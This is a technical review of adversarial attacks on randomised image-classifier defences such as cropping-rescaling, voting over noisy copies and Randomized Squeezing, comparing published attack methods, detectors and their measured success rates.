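A deterministic classifier would give the same answer all 20 times. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a randomised classifier the nag factor. The attacker needs no gradient, only the returned label and a setting where failed attempts have little consequence.

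Lucas and colleagues tested the effect on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that votes over noisy copies. They labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, split them into separate votes and compared these with votes that always used the same noise. As the number of tries grew, accuracy with random noise fell below accuracy with fixed noise for every vote size they tested, including 100 copies per vote.

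The 88% figure assumes that every try has a 10% chance of fooling the defence on a given picture. It can't be applied to a 10% success rate over a test set, because the same 10% of pictures might be misclassified on every try and the rest never. Combining many crops pushes each picture's chance of being misclassified towards 0 or 100%, so retrying mainly helps an attacker who has already almost fooled the defence. If the network gives one particular wrong label on 40% of a picture's crops and the right label on the rest, a majority vote over 30 crops is wrong about one time in ten, and at least one of 20 tries succeeds 88% of the time. If the wrong label's share is 30%, a vote is wrong less than 1% of the time, and at least one of 20 tries succeeds only about 12% of the time.

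A defender can remove the effect by fixing the random seed, and Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defences in general. For votes over noisy copies, fixing the noise made no difference to accuracy under a gradient attack once each vote used about five copies. The evidence for fixing the noise is weaker for DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with random noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with a single fixed one. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survives, but a drop of 21 points is not trivial, though it may only mean that the random noise was hindering a standard attack. With fixed crops, an attacker who knew the squares could fit the change to exactly those 30, and overfitting to them would no longer weaken the attack.

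### What defenders say in reply

*Stochastic Security*, which proposes a defence that runs an image through a long random process before classifying it, argues that attackers should average over enough draws of that process to approximate the full prediction before they count an attack as successful. Attackers commonly judge success from a single draw or from the 10 to 30 they used in the attack, and such a noisy estimate can be wrong on an image that the average over all possible draws would classify correctly.

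This demand is fair, but it does little to support cropping-rescaling. It would matter for an attack that succeeded on, say, a third of images. Chance might occasionally change the predicted label when the average over 30 crops is close, but it cannot produce one chosen label out of 1,000 for every image in a large test. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Athalye and colleagues applied to random resizing and padding also makes success harder for the attacker, because succeeding on a single draw is not enough.

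After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues noted that the defence may hold up better if the attacker doesn't fully know the quilting process, which depends on a library of patches. Cropping involves far fewer details that a defender could keep secret, and an attacker who doesn't know the exact crop size can include several sizes in the expectation.

The case for randomness is stronger against attackers who cannot compute gradients and must learn from the scores the classifier returns. Such an attacker makes a small change and keeps or discards it depending on how the loss moves. If the defender transforms every query at random, the loss may move because of the transformation rather than the change. Gao and colleagues accept that random pre-processing makes attacks harder when the attacker has few queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still lists it among the standard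 ways to mislead attackers of this kind, but warns that it can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Gao and colleagues add that a patient attacker might work out the transformation without access to the system's internals and then average over it on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the range of transformations.

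## Attacking the vote over noisy copies

Region-based classification mainly stops attacks that end just past the decision boundary, so an attacker who knows about the vote can push the image further past it. The vote's protection then depends on how much larger the change has to be.

### Stretching a finished change

Cao and Gong tested the simplest version themselves. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on the point classifier, which produces a change $\delta$, and then exaggerates it:

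$$x'' = x + (1+\alpha)\,\delta$$

The attack clips values below 0 or above 1. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the change is 25% larger, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is twice as large. The attacker only needs a good value for $\alpha$ and does not have to compute any more gradients.

On MNIST, the targeted Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack had produced the chosen label in only 0.2% of votes. Stretching its changes by 25% raised this to 50%, and doubling them raised it to 64%, the best result for any stretched attack on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, the $L_\infty$ version did best, rising from 2.7% to 50% at $\alpha = 0.75$ and to 85% at $\alpha = 1.8$.

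Beyond these values, the success rate fell again. A straight line that enters the region labelled "cat" will often leave it and enter a third region. The targeted attack then fails, but the label is still wrong. The 64% and 85% therefore probably understate how often the vote mislabelled the stretched images.

### Raising the confidence margin

The attacker can instead optimise the change again with a larger confidence margin $\kappa$. This works better than stretching because the optimiser can search for a new direction that favours the wrong label more strongly. Cao and Gong found that the targeted attack fooled the vote every time on MNIST once $\kappa$ was about 20, with changes 70% larger on average than at $\kappa = 0$. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be 100% larger to succeed every time. They computed these attacks on the point classifier too, so the optimisation did not account for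 the noise.

A single $\kappa$ for the whole test set gives many images a bigger change than they need. Cao and Gong also ran a combined attack that tries several values of $\kappa$, up to 40, and keeps the smallest change that works on each image. (The untargeted version includes DeepFool as well.) It succeeded on every image against both classifiers, with these average Euclidean lengths:

| Dataset and goal | Point classifier | Vote | Increase |
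|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, chosen label | 2.01 | 2.65 | 32% |
| MNIST, any wrong label | 1.35 | 1.58 | 17% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 0.18 | 0.26 | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.11 | 0.19 | 73% |

The attacker has to check each candidate against the vote, which is easy for anyone who has the weights and knows $r$.

Cao and Gong replied that some of these images are no longer adversarial examples, because a person would not recognise the original digit either. Among the high-confidence examples, they cited a 2 altered to be classified as a 9, a 4 altered to be classified as a 0 and a 9 altered to be classified as a 1. Among the examples with doubled changes, a 5 had become nearly unrecognisable. They concluded that the attacks' true success rates are lower than the measured ones.

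That is a reasonable objection on MNIST, where the high-confidence changes amount to about 30 grey levels per pixel. It is much weaker against an attacker who will accept any wrong label, since changes only 17% larger than the minimum were enough. It hardly applies on CIFAR-10, where doubling the original change gives an RMS distortion of less than two grey levels, which nobody would notice in a photograph.

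### OptMargin

He and colleagues designed an attack for the vote itself, which they call OptMargin. The attacker replaces the vote with a small group of classifiers, each of which applies the same network to the image after a fixed shift $v_i$. The attack then looks for the smallest change that fools the whole group. With $y$ for the true label, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\Big(0,\; Z(x'+v_i)_y - \max_{j\neq y} Z(x'+v_i)_j\Big)$$

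This is the Carlini-Wagner attack with 20 penalty terms instead of one. Each term covers one shifted copy and drops to zero once the network mislabels that copy. The confidence margin is zero, so only the shifts provide a margin of safety.

Nineteen of the shifts are random, orthogonal to one another and equal in length. The twentieth is zero, so that the image also fools the point classifier. EOT draws new shifts at every step, but here the attacker draws them once and keeps them throughout, which He and colleagues found made the optimisation more stable.

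### Why 20 copies are enough

He and colleagues chose the shifts so that a random perturbation would be likely to lie between them, but this can't be literally true for large images. A 299 by 299 pixel image, the usual input size for the network they used on ImageNet, has 268,203 pixel values. A random noise vector has less than 1% of its length in the space spanned by 19 directions, so the noise in the defender's copies lies almost entirely outside that space.

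A better explanation is that the 19 shifts are a sample of the random shifts of that length. If such shifts restored the true label half the time, 19 independent ones would all leave the wrong label in place with a probability of about one in 500,000. The attacker also requires all 20 copies to be misclassified, which is more than necessary, because the defender's vote can fail when only half of them are.

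This sample is biased because the optimiser fits the image to those particular shifts. The same problem weakened the attack on 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding. OptMargin is partly protected because its shifts are longer than the defender's noise. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they have an RMS size of eight grey levels, compared with 2.9 for the vote's noise. If the boundary curves back towards the image, it does so by an amount that grows with the square of the distance and is about seven times larger at the attacker's distance than at the defender's. An image that keeps its wrong label under the longer shifts should therefore keep it by a wide margin under the shorter ones. The network's gradients probably also differ less between noisy copies than between different croppings or resizings, though He and colleagues did not measure this.

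A larger vote would not help the defender much. Drawing 1,000 copies instead of 100 estimates each label's share of the hypercube more accurately, but if the wrong label has 80% of the hypercube, the extra copies only make the vote more likely to return that label.

The attack is slow but feasible. It runs up to 1,000 steps for each of four values of $c$, which requires up to 80,000 gradient computations per image with 20 copies. The slowest case, a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, took about eight minutes per image on a single graphics card. He and colleagues point out that the attacker processes 20 copies while the defender processes 100. This compares how much the copies slow each side, but the attacker still does far more total work.

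### Results on digits and small photographs

Against a vote over 100 copies, OptMargin reduced accuracy to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% and 71% for the attack that looked only for the smallest change. The average RMS distortion rose from 0.073 to 0.158 on MNIST and from 0.82 to 1.13 grey levels on CIFAR-10. The changes to the digits are visible, but He and colleagues report that the original digit is still distinct, which at least partly answers the objection about lost classes.

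On CIFAR-10, the vote forced the attacker to make a change about 37% larger. Training on PGD examples alone made the smallest change that fooled the network more than four times as large. Adding the vote to the PGD-trained network helped little. OptMargin then needed a change of 4.08 grey levels, compared with 3.83 for the attack that ignored the vote, and again left 5% accuracy.

It is less clear that OptMargin beats a well-chosen confidence margin. He and colleagues tried only $\kappa = 40$, found that it made the changes much larger (2.86 grey levels on CIFAR-10) and did not test it against the vote. When any wrong label counted as success, Cao and Gong's combined attack fooled the vote on every MNIST image with an increase of only 17% in the size of the change, while OptMargin more than doubled it. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin had the smaller increase, 37% compared with 73%. The two groups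 used different networks, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes an attack that needs no gradients, only the labels a classifier returns. It finds the boundary by binary search, estimates which way the boundary faces from the labels of nearby random points, and takes a step. Against region-based classification on MNIST, with 2,000 queries per image, the attack had a success rate of 82% with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value, and 93% with changes of Euclidean length up to 3.0. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries it did about as well as a white-box BPDA attack that takes gradients at randomly shifted copies. Randomness near the boundary made the binary search less reliable but slowed the attack only slightly. Against a network trained on PGD examples, the same attack had a success rate of only 11% with 50,000 queries and changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value.

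### The test on ImageNet

The only one of these tests on ImageNet is in an appendix to He and colleagues' paper. They used 450 validation images, an Inception-ResNet network and a hypercube with $r = 0.02$, the value from CIFAR-10. Accuracy is top-1, in per cent:

| Images | RMS distortion | In grey levels | Point classifier | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | – | 65 | 66 |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change | 0.000526 | 0.13 | 0 | 64 |
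| OptMargin | 0.00101 | 0.26 | 0 | 16 |
| FGSM | 0.0308 | 7.9 | 22 | 22 |

The vote does not lower accuracy on unaltered images, and it corrects almost every image altered by the smallest possible amount. But OptMargin alters images about twice as much and cuts accuracy from 64% to 16%. The vote makes no difference against FGSM, which pushes images far past the boundary.

He and colleagues call these results preliminary, because 450 images cannot cover 1,000 classes. The 65% accuracy on unaltered images is also oddly low. This kind of network usually labels around 80% of ImageNet correctly, and they don't explain the gap. Neither problem casts much doubt on the effect of OptMargin, because the sampling error with 450 images is only about two percentage points and the attacks are compared on the same network.

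Both optimised changes average well below one grey level per value. Rounding the altered picture to whole grey levels would erase most of either change, so an attacker who has to send an ordinary image file would need a somewhat larger one. That would still be well within the eight grey levels that papers on ImageNet often allow, which is about 30 times OptMargin's average.

A defender might respond by increasing $r$, since 0.02 did not lower accuracy on unaltered images. But OptMargin's shifts already match the length of the noise from a hypercube with $r \approx 0.054$, and the attacker can lengthen them further.

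### Why a small change survives larger noise

Noise drawn uniformly between $-0.02$ and $0.02$ has an RMS size of $0.02/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.0115, which is 11 times OptMargin's 0.00101. Most images still kept the wrong label after the noise was added, because the label depends mainly on movement across the boundary, while RMS distortion measures the total length of a change.

Let $u$ be the direction of the attacker's change, scaled to length 1, and let $\eta_j$ be the noise on pixel value $j$. The noise moves the image along $u$ by $\sum_j u_j\eta_j$. The $\eta_j$ are independent, each with variance $r^2/3$, so

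$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j u_j\eta_j\Big) = \frac{r^2}{3}\sum_j u_j^2 = \frac{r^2}{3}$$

The typical movement along $u$ is therefore 0.0115, however many pixel values the picture has. The total length of the noise, on the other hand, grows with $\sqrt{n}$. For 268,203 values, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 518, which gives:

- 5.98 for the total length of the noise;
- 0.52 for the length of OptMargin's change;
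- 0.0115 for the noise's typical movement in the direction of that change.

The noise is much longer than the attacker's change, but nearly all of it is perpendicular to that change. Along the direction of the change, the noise moves the image only about 1/45 as far as the attacker did, so it has practically no chance of undoing the attack.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a general form of this. If the boundary is flat, noise in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial change to reach the boundary.

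But the results don't fit a flat boundary. The smallest change that caused a misclassification on ImageNet had an average length of 0.27. If the boundary were flat, making that change 0.023 longer, or about 8%, would put the image two standard deviations past the boundary, and 98% of the noisy copies would keep the wrong label. The vote then could not reliably correct even the smallest changes. In fact it corrected nearly all of them, and OptMargin's changes were 92% longer.

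Curvature explains the difference. A noisy copy lands about 6 units to the side of the image, and over that distance a boundary with average curvature $\bar\kappa$ bends by about $17.9\,\bar\kappa$. If $\bar\kappa = 0.005$, the curvature of a circle with a radius of 200, the boundary bends by 0.09, nearly eight times the distance the noise typically moves a copy across it. Almost every copy of an image that has only just crossed the boundary therefore lands back on the true label's side.

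An image that lies 0.25 past the boundary, roughly the difference in length between the two attacks' changes, is still 0.16 past it after allowing for the bend. That is about 14 standard deviations, so almost every copy keeps the wrong label. The average curvature of 0.005 is only an illustration, but any value between about 0.0015 and 0.0125 gives the same two outcomes. The 16% of images that the vote still labelled correctly may have had more strongly curved boundaries nearby.

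A boundary this curved bends by less than 0.001 over the length of the attacker's change, so an attacker can treat it as flat when choosing a step and make almost no error. But the same approximation gives a defender the wrong answer when predicting the vote. The proof by Fawzi and colleagues extends to curved boundaries, but at these distances it would require a curvature below about three millionths, so it doesn't cover this case.

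Other measurements on ImageNet networks also point to curvature. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures how much Gaussian noise a network tolerates around a picture before fewer than 70% of the noisy copies keep the picture's label. On pictures of goldfinches, VGG-16 tolerated about 13 times as much noise around the originals as around adversarial versions, and AlexNet about three times as much. Along a straight line from a goldfinch to an adversarial image labelled "indigo bunting", the tolerance dropped sharply where the line crossed the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, the tolerance would have been about the same on both sides, so the boundary there must bend in favour of the original class.

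However, noise does not always restore the true label. In some of Bell and colleagues' examples, the adversarial label lost its lead as the noise grew, but the original label never regained it. In those cases, a vote would return a third label that is also wrong.

The curvature test that Fawzi and colleagues proposed in 2017 has much the same weakness as the vote. On ImageNet pictures altered by DeepFool, it recovered the original label for 92% of images with GoogLeNet, 88% with CaffeNet and 74% with VGG-19. When Fawzi and colleagues made the changes for GoogLeNet two and then five times larger, the test became worse at telling altered pictures from originals. Curvature describes the decision boundary near the image, and a larger change moves the image away from that boundary.

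### A detector that measures distances to the boundary

Although OptMargin images withstand the vote's noise, they are still less robust to random noise than ordinary pictures. He and colleagues used this to build a detector, which flags suspicious images instead of correcting their labels. It works as follows:

1. As in their boundary measurements, move outwards from the image in small steps in a thousand or more random directions, and record where the label changes and to what.
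2. Sort the distances, and work out what share of the directions lead to the most common new label, to the top two and to the top three.
3. Pass these numbers to a small neural network trained to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones.

The vote looks at one fixed distance, while the detector looks at all of them and also uses the mixture of neighbouring labels.

For ImageNet, He and colleagues trained the detector on 350 images and tested it on another 100. It wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary images and missed 3% of OptMargin images. For the smallest-change attack, the figures were 1% and 0%. With so few test images, the true rate of false alarms could easily be 8% or 9%, and even 4% would be a burden for a service that mostly receives ordinary pictures. The measurements are also slow, taking up to about 70 seconds per image on CIFAR-10. Ordinary images take longest because the search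 has further to go before the label changes.

The detector's accuracy also depends on which attack produced its training examples. A version trained on smallest-change examples missed 57% of OptMargin images on CIFAR-10 and 74% on MNIST. Training on OptMargin examples reduced these rates to 5% and 7%, but the detector then wrongly flagged 8% to 10% of ordinary images. An attacker who acts after the detector is trained can look for a kind of example that the training set did not include.

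FGSM, a one-step attack from 2014, already comes close to producing such images. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy from 65% to 22% with changes of eight grey levels. A detector trained on FGSM examples missed 41% of them and wrongly flagged 39% of ordinary images, little better than guessing. He and colleagues found that the network's classifications around FGSM images resemble those around ordinary images much more closely. FGSM therefore gets past both the vote and the detector on many images, provided the attacker may make changes that large.

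Nobody seems to have published an attack aimed at this detector. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the boundary distances of ordinary images, but evidence from similar detectors suggests that this is possible.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add noise to a picture and measure how the differences between logits change. If the picture is adversarial, the noise tends to shift these differences towards the true class. They doubted that plain noise could restore labels without reducing accuracy too much, so they used it only to measure these shifts. Their test caught 99% of adversarial examples on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 1% false alarms, and they reported that even an attacker who knew of the test could not evade it.

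Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, evaded Roth and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Averaging the attack over noisy copies, which Roth and colleagues had considered, worked only partly, because at most noise levels the test still caught about half of the examples or more at a 5% false-alarm rate. Hosseini and colleagues instead computed the average logits of ordinary pictures in each class, with and without noise, and optimised the adversarial image to match both averages for the chosen class. Detection fell to 2.2% or less at the same false-alarm rate, which is worse than chance. The new examples were nearly as robust to noise as ordinary pictures, and the true class was never the most likely label at any noise level.

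Retraining a detector on these examples raised detection to 62.7%, but attacking the new detector directly lowered it to 1.7%. Repeating this cycle throughout training left detection at 2.9%.

The defence in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) is closer to the boundary-distance detector. It accepts a picture only if the label is stable under random noise and an attack can still reach a nearby boundary. The reasoning is that ordinary pictures meet both conditions, while an adversarial example usually fails one because it is either unstable under noise or too far inside the wrong region. Tramèr and colleagues first made a high-confidence adversarial example with 100 steps of PGD, then moved it back along the straight line towards the original picture. Often, a point on the line kept the wrong label under noise and was close enough to the boundary to pass the test. If no point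 passed, they made a new example and searched again.

The detector of He and colleagues would be harder to evade, because an attacker would have to match a distribution of distances and a mixture of neighbouring labels instead of two numbers. The detector also finds those distances by searching in small steps, which provides no useful gradient. But OptMargin already controls one point of that distribution, and an attacker could extend it by using shifts of many lengths and steering some of the longer ones towards other labels. Such images would need larger changes than OptMargin's quarter of a grey level, but the usual budgets on ImageNet allow them.

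## How the outcome depends on what the attacker knows

The strongest attacks on cropping-rescaling and on region-based classification come from different groups, who used different networks, pictures and budgets. Sharad and colleagues attacked both defences on the same 100 ImageNet pictures, with white-box attacks fitted to each. Their gray-box comparison is less rigorous, because they took the figures for one defence from its designers and simplified the other. They also proposed a third randomised defence, which helps separate the effect of noise from the effect of how the defender processes the noisy picture.

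### A security game

Sharad and colleagues define security for classifiers through a game between an attacker and the classifier, as cryptographers often do for other systems, and call it evasion under chosen-sample attacks. The attacker starts with a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, a number $N$ of images to submit, a set of labelled pictures and a description of the classifier. A white-box attacker gets a complete description, a gray-box attacker gets one that leaves out the defence, and a black-box attacker gets only public information.

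The attacker can then use two services, or oracles:

1. The first takes any image and returns the classifier's label.
2. The second takes an original picture $x$, an altered version $x'$ and a wanted label. It runs the classifier once on $x'$ and counts a success if the label is the wanted one and $x'$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

The game ends after $N$ submissions, and the attacker's score is the number of successes divided by $N$. A defence is effective against an attack if it greatly lowers the score at the same budget, or if the attack needs a much larger budget to reach the same score.

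The second oracle exists because a randomised classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples. The same picture may fool it on one draw and not on the next. The attacker may submit only one altered version of each original, which prevents inflating the score with near-copies of a single success. But the rule also excludes an attacker who resubmits the same picture until it works. A picture that fools the classifier on one draw in ten adds only 0.1 to the expected number of successes, however easy it would be to retry.

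### Randomized Squeezing

The group's own defence builds on feature squeezing, an older method that removes fine detail from a picture so that the attacker has less to work with. The defender takes three steps:

1. Add a random number between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to every pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Squeeze the noisy picture. The defender can round each value to 16 or 32 levels (4 or 5 bits), replace each pixel with the median of a small window, or average similar patches.
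3. Run the unchanged network once.

Apart from the clipping, step 1 draws a random point from the hypercube used in region-based classification, with $r = \delta$. The defender then labels that single point instead of taking a vote, so each prediction needs only one run of the network. Sharad and colleagues generate the noise from a fresh secret key for every picture, because noise that an attacker can predict gives no protection.

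For ImageNet they chose $\delta = 0.1$, or about 26 grey levels. This is strong noise, five times the $r = 0.02$ that He and colleagues used on ImageNet.

### When the attacker does not know of the defence

The network is a ready-made MobileNet, a small model with 68.36% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. Sharad and colleagues tested nine gray-box attacks, using 100 altered pictures for each. They classified every picture 200 times with fresh noise and averaged the results. Averaging removes the variation caused by the noise, but the results still depend on which pictures were chosen, so a figure near 50% has a standard error of up to five points.

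The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Carlini-Wagner column is for a targeted $L_2$ attack, and the average covers all nine attacks.

| Defence | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Average | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 2.8 | 69.7 |
| 4-bit rounding | 5 | 4 | 44 | 84 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| 2 by 2 median | 22 | 28 | 72 | 81 | 68.1 | 65.4 |
| Noise alone | 34.7 | 56.3 | 68.8 | 79.1 | 67.8 | 64.0 |
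| Noise, then 4-bit rounding | 35.6 | 56.1 | 70.9 | 79.1 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
| Noise, then 2 by 2 median | 53.4 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 57.0 |

For region-based classification, Sharad and colleagues report 34.7% against FGSM and 79% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. These match the figures for noise alone, and they explain in a footnote that their version classifies one noisy copy instead of taking a vote. They reason that an attacker can choose to defeat most of the copies anyway. That is fair for a white-box attacker, but a gray-box attacker isn't targeting the copies. Against a gray-box attacker, a vote would raise accuracy on pictures where the true label covers most of the hypercube and lower it where a wrong label does, so the full method, with a vote, might do better or worse than 34.7% and 79%.

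Cropping-rescaling scores 45% to 65% against FGSM and 40% to 65% against Carlini-Wagner. Sharad and colleagues adapted these figures from Guo and colleagues, who had used a ResNet-50. Cropping-rescaling's score on unattacked images is about 65%, the top of both ranges.

The two sets of figures also cover different pictures. In the table, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack is higher than accuracy on untouched pictures, which makes sense only if the attacked pictures were mostly ones that the network had labelled correctly. Guo and colleagues' percentages cover all test pictures. MobileNet gets 68% of pictures right, so on the same basis the table's 79% under Carlini-Wagner becomes about 54%, and its 34.7% under FGSM becomes about 24%. The single noisy copy then looks roughly level with the crops against Carlini-Wagner and clearly worse against FGSM, though even the second comparison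 is uncertain because the networks differ.

Sharad and colleagues conclude that randomness strengthens feature squeezing. This is clearly true for rounding, where noise raises the average accuracy from 52% to 68%, but noise without any rounding does just as well. Adding noise to the median filter more than doubles its accuracy against both versions of FGSM but lowers it against Carlini-Wagner, and the average falls slightly. It is hard to tell how much the defences with noise reduce accuracy on untouched pictures. Their figures come from only 200 pictures, which gives a standard error of more than three points. The 69.7% for the plain network cannot come from the same 200, because accuracy on 200 pictures is always a multiple of 0.5%. It seems to come from the original paper on feature squeezing.

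### When the attacker knows the defence

For the white-box tests, Sharad and colleagues gave each of the 100 pictures a random wrong label as its target. They fitted the attack to the defence:

- Against cropping-rescaling they used EOT alone, since cropping and enlarging are differentiable.
- Against region-based classification they used BPDA. With one noisy copy and no vote, there is little left for BPDA to approximate except the clipping, so this amounts to an ordinary gradient attack through the noise.
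- Against Randomized Squeezing with rounding they combined the two, BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise.

The noise in Randomized Squeezing actually makes the rounding easier to attack. Let $g$ round a value to one of 16 levels, which are 1/15 apart. Averaged over noise between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and away from the limits at 0 and 1, the rounded value has the slope

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x+\eta)\big] = \frac{g(x+0.1)-g(x-0.1)}{0.2}$$

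The interval from $x-0.1$ to $x+0.1$ is exactly three levels wide, so the numerator is always 3/15, or 0.2, and the slope is 1. BPDA usually treats the slope of rounding as 1, which is exactly right on average with this noise but only a rough approximation for a fixed picture.

Each step of the attack aimed to make the network more confident in the wrong label than the step before. Sharad and colleagues plotted the average probability of that label against the number of steps and against the normalised $L_2$ dissimilarity:

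| Defence | Setting | Steps to reach a probability of 0.6 | Dissimilarity for high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping-rescaling | 120-pixel crops | 20 | – |
| Cropping-rescaling | Two other crop sizes | 35 and 50 | – |
| Region-based, one copy | $\delta = 0.1$ | 35 | above 0.025 |
| Region-based, one copy | $\delta = 0.2$ | 100 | above 0.035 |
| Randomized Squeezing | $\delta = 0.1$ | 45 | above 0.025 |
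| Randomized Squeezing | $\delta = 0.2$ | 140 | above 0.035 |

Without randomness, the attack reached a probability of 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps, at a dissimilarity below 0.02.

With enough steps the probability approached 1 against every defence, though Sharad and colleagues extrapolated parts of the curves. They plotted probabilities rather than success rates, but the two are closely linked when the probability is near 1. If the average probability is 0.95, at most one picture in ten can have a probability below one half, and the classifier always predicts a label that has more than half the probability. They concluded that none of the three defences can deter a white-box attacker. For cropping-rescaling, this agrees with the 0% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues and Gao and colleagues reported.

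Sharad and colleagues also conclude that both noise-based defences outperform cropping-rescaling. This holds at $\delta = 0.2$, but at $\delta = 0.1$, the strength they recommend, the slowest cropping setting to break took 50 steps, more than either noise-based defence.

### Whether more randomness costs the attacker more

Within each defence, doubling $\delta$ roughly tripled the number of steps and raised the dissimilarity by about 40%. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this "may be good enough" where the attacker has little time or can make only small changes.

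However, the two measurements are not independent. Each step is meant to increase the confidence further, so an attack that runs longer will usually end with a larger change. The distortions are therefore likely to be larger than an attacker needs. An attacker who looked for the smallest change that works on most draws could probably succeed with less distortion, as OptMargin did against the vote.

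The stronger setting, with noise of up to 51 grey levels per value, also makes the network worse at recognising anything. Sharad and colleagues found that accuracy on untouched pictures falls as $\delta$ grows. This may explain part of the attacker's difficulty, because a network that can barely recognise the picture doesn't assign high confidence to the attacker's label either. Gao and colleagues described this effect for networks that had not been trained on noise.

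Even at $\delta = 0.2$, the change stays small. A dissimilarity of 0.035 is about 4.5 grey levels for an image with an RMS pixel value of 0.5. Guo and colleagues allowed nearly eight grey levels when they tested attackers who did not know about the crops.

Time is also a weak barrier. A backward pass through a network takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 100 steps with one noisy copy each take about as much as 300 classifications. Region-based classification, as Sharad and colleagues describe it, takes 10,000 classifications for one vote. Averaging over 30 copies at every step would multiply the attacker's computation by thirty, but a graphics card would still finish in seconds or minutes on a network as small as MobileNet. Someone who uploads a photograph can spend hours preparing it. Time is a more plausible barrier for an attacker who has to alter a live camera feed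 before the classifier receives it, although that attacker can prepare the change in advance if the camera is fixed and the scene hardly changes.

### Attacks that transfer from another network

An attacker who doesn't have the target network's weights can compute gradients on a different network, the surrogate, and hope that the altered image also fools the target. Iterated attacks are often bad at this because they fit the changes too closely to the surrogate.

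Xie and colleagues had seen a similar effect when testing random resizing and padding as a defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest in which the defence took part, counts the possible positions of a $W'$ by $H'$ picture in a $W''$ by $H''$ frame as

$$(W''-W'+1)\times(H''-H'+1)$$

A picture of 330 by 330 pixels has only four possible positions in a frame of 331 by 331, but images that an iterated attack had fitted to one position were still much less effective in the others.

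Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, turned the defence into a tool for the attacker. At each step, with probability $p$, the attacker resizes the current picture to a random size from 299 to 329 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. The attacker then takes the gradient through this transformation:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(T(x^t;p),\,y))\big)$$

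Here $T(x;p)$ is the transformed picture with probability $p$ and the original picture otherwise. Input diversity is close to EOT with one draw per step, but it is meant to keep the change from fitting one network too closely, whereas EOT is meant to make the change survive the defender's transformations.

The method works best together with momentum, which adds a share of the earlier gradients to each new one. Xie and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception v3 with changes of up to 15 grey levels. The table gives the share of pictures, in per cent, that each network then mislabelled, out of 5,000 that all the networks had labelled correctly:

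| Attack on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| With input diversity | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 4.7 |
| With both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 7.0 |

Iterated FGSM succeeds more often than one-step FGSM on the surrogate but less often on every other network. With input diversity added, the iterated attack outperforms one-step FGSM on Inception v4. A larger $p$ improves transfer but somewhat lowers success on the surrogate. These tests used $p = 0.5$.

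### Transferred images against random resizing

Xie and colleagues also attacked the leading defences from the 2017 contest, including their own random resizing and padding, which had come second. They used eight surrogates at once and budgets between 4 and 16 grey levels. Iterated FGSM succeeded against random resizing on 35.6% of pictures. Input diversity raised this to 58.4%, and input diversity with momentum to 69.8%. Against the contest's winner, which cleans pictures with a denoising network, iterated FGSM succeeded on only 14.0% of pictures and input diversity with momentum on 20.0%.

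These were probably not pure black-box attacks. Xie and colleagues' strongest published defence applies the random steps before an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, and a network of that kind was among the eight surrogates. If the contest entry used the same one, the attack was closer to gray-box, and the results directly show the effect of the random steps. They cut the success of iterated FGSM from 96.4% to 35.6%, but that of the combined attack only from 92.4% to 69.8%. An attacker who crafts the attack using randomly resized images would remove most of the protection.

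Later benchmarks report very different attack success rates against random resizing. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated adversarial images on a ResNet-50, allowing changes of up to 16 grey levels. Plain PGD succeeded on 98.2% of images, and the input diversity attack succeeded on 100%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) reports a success rate of only 8.0% for input diversity with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

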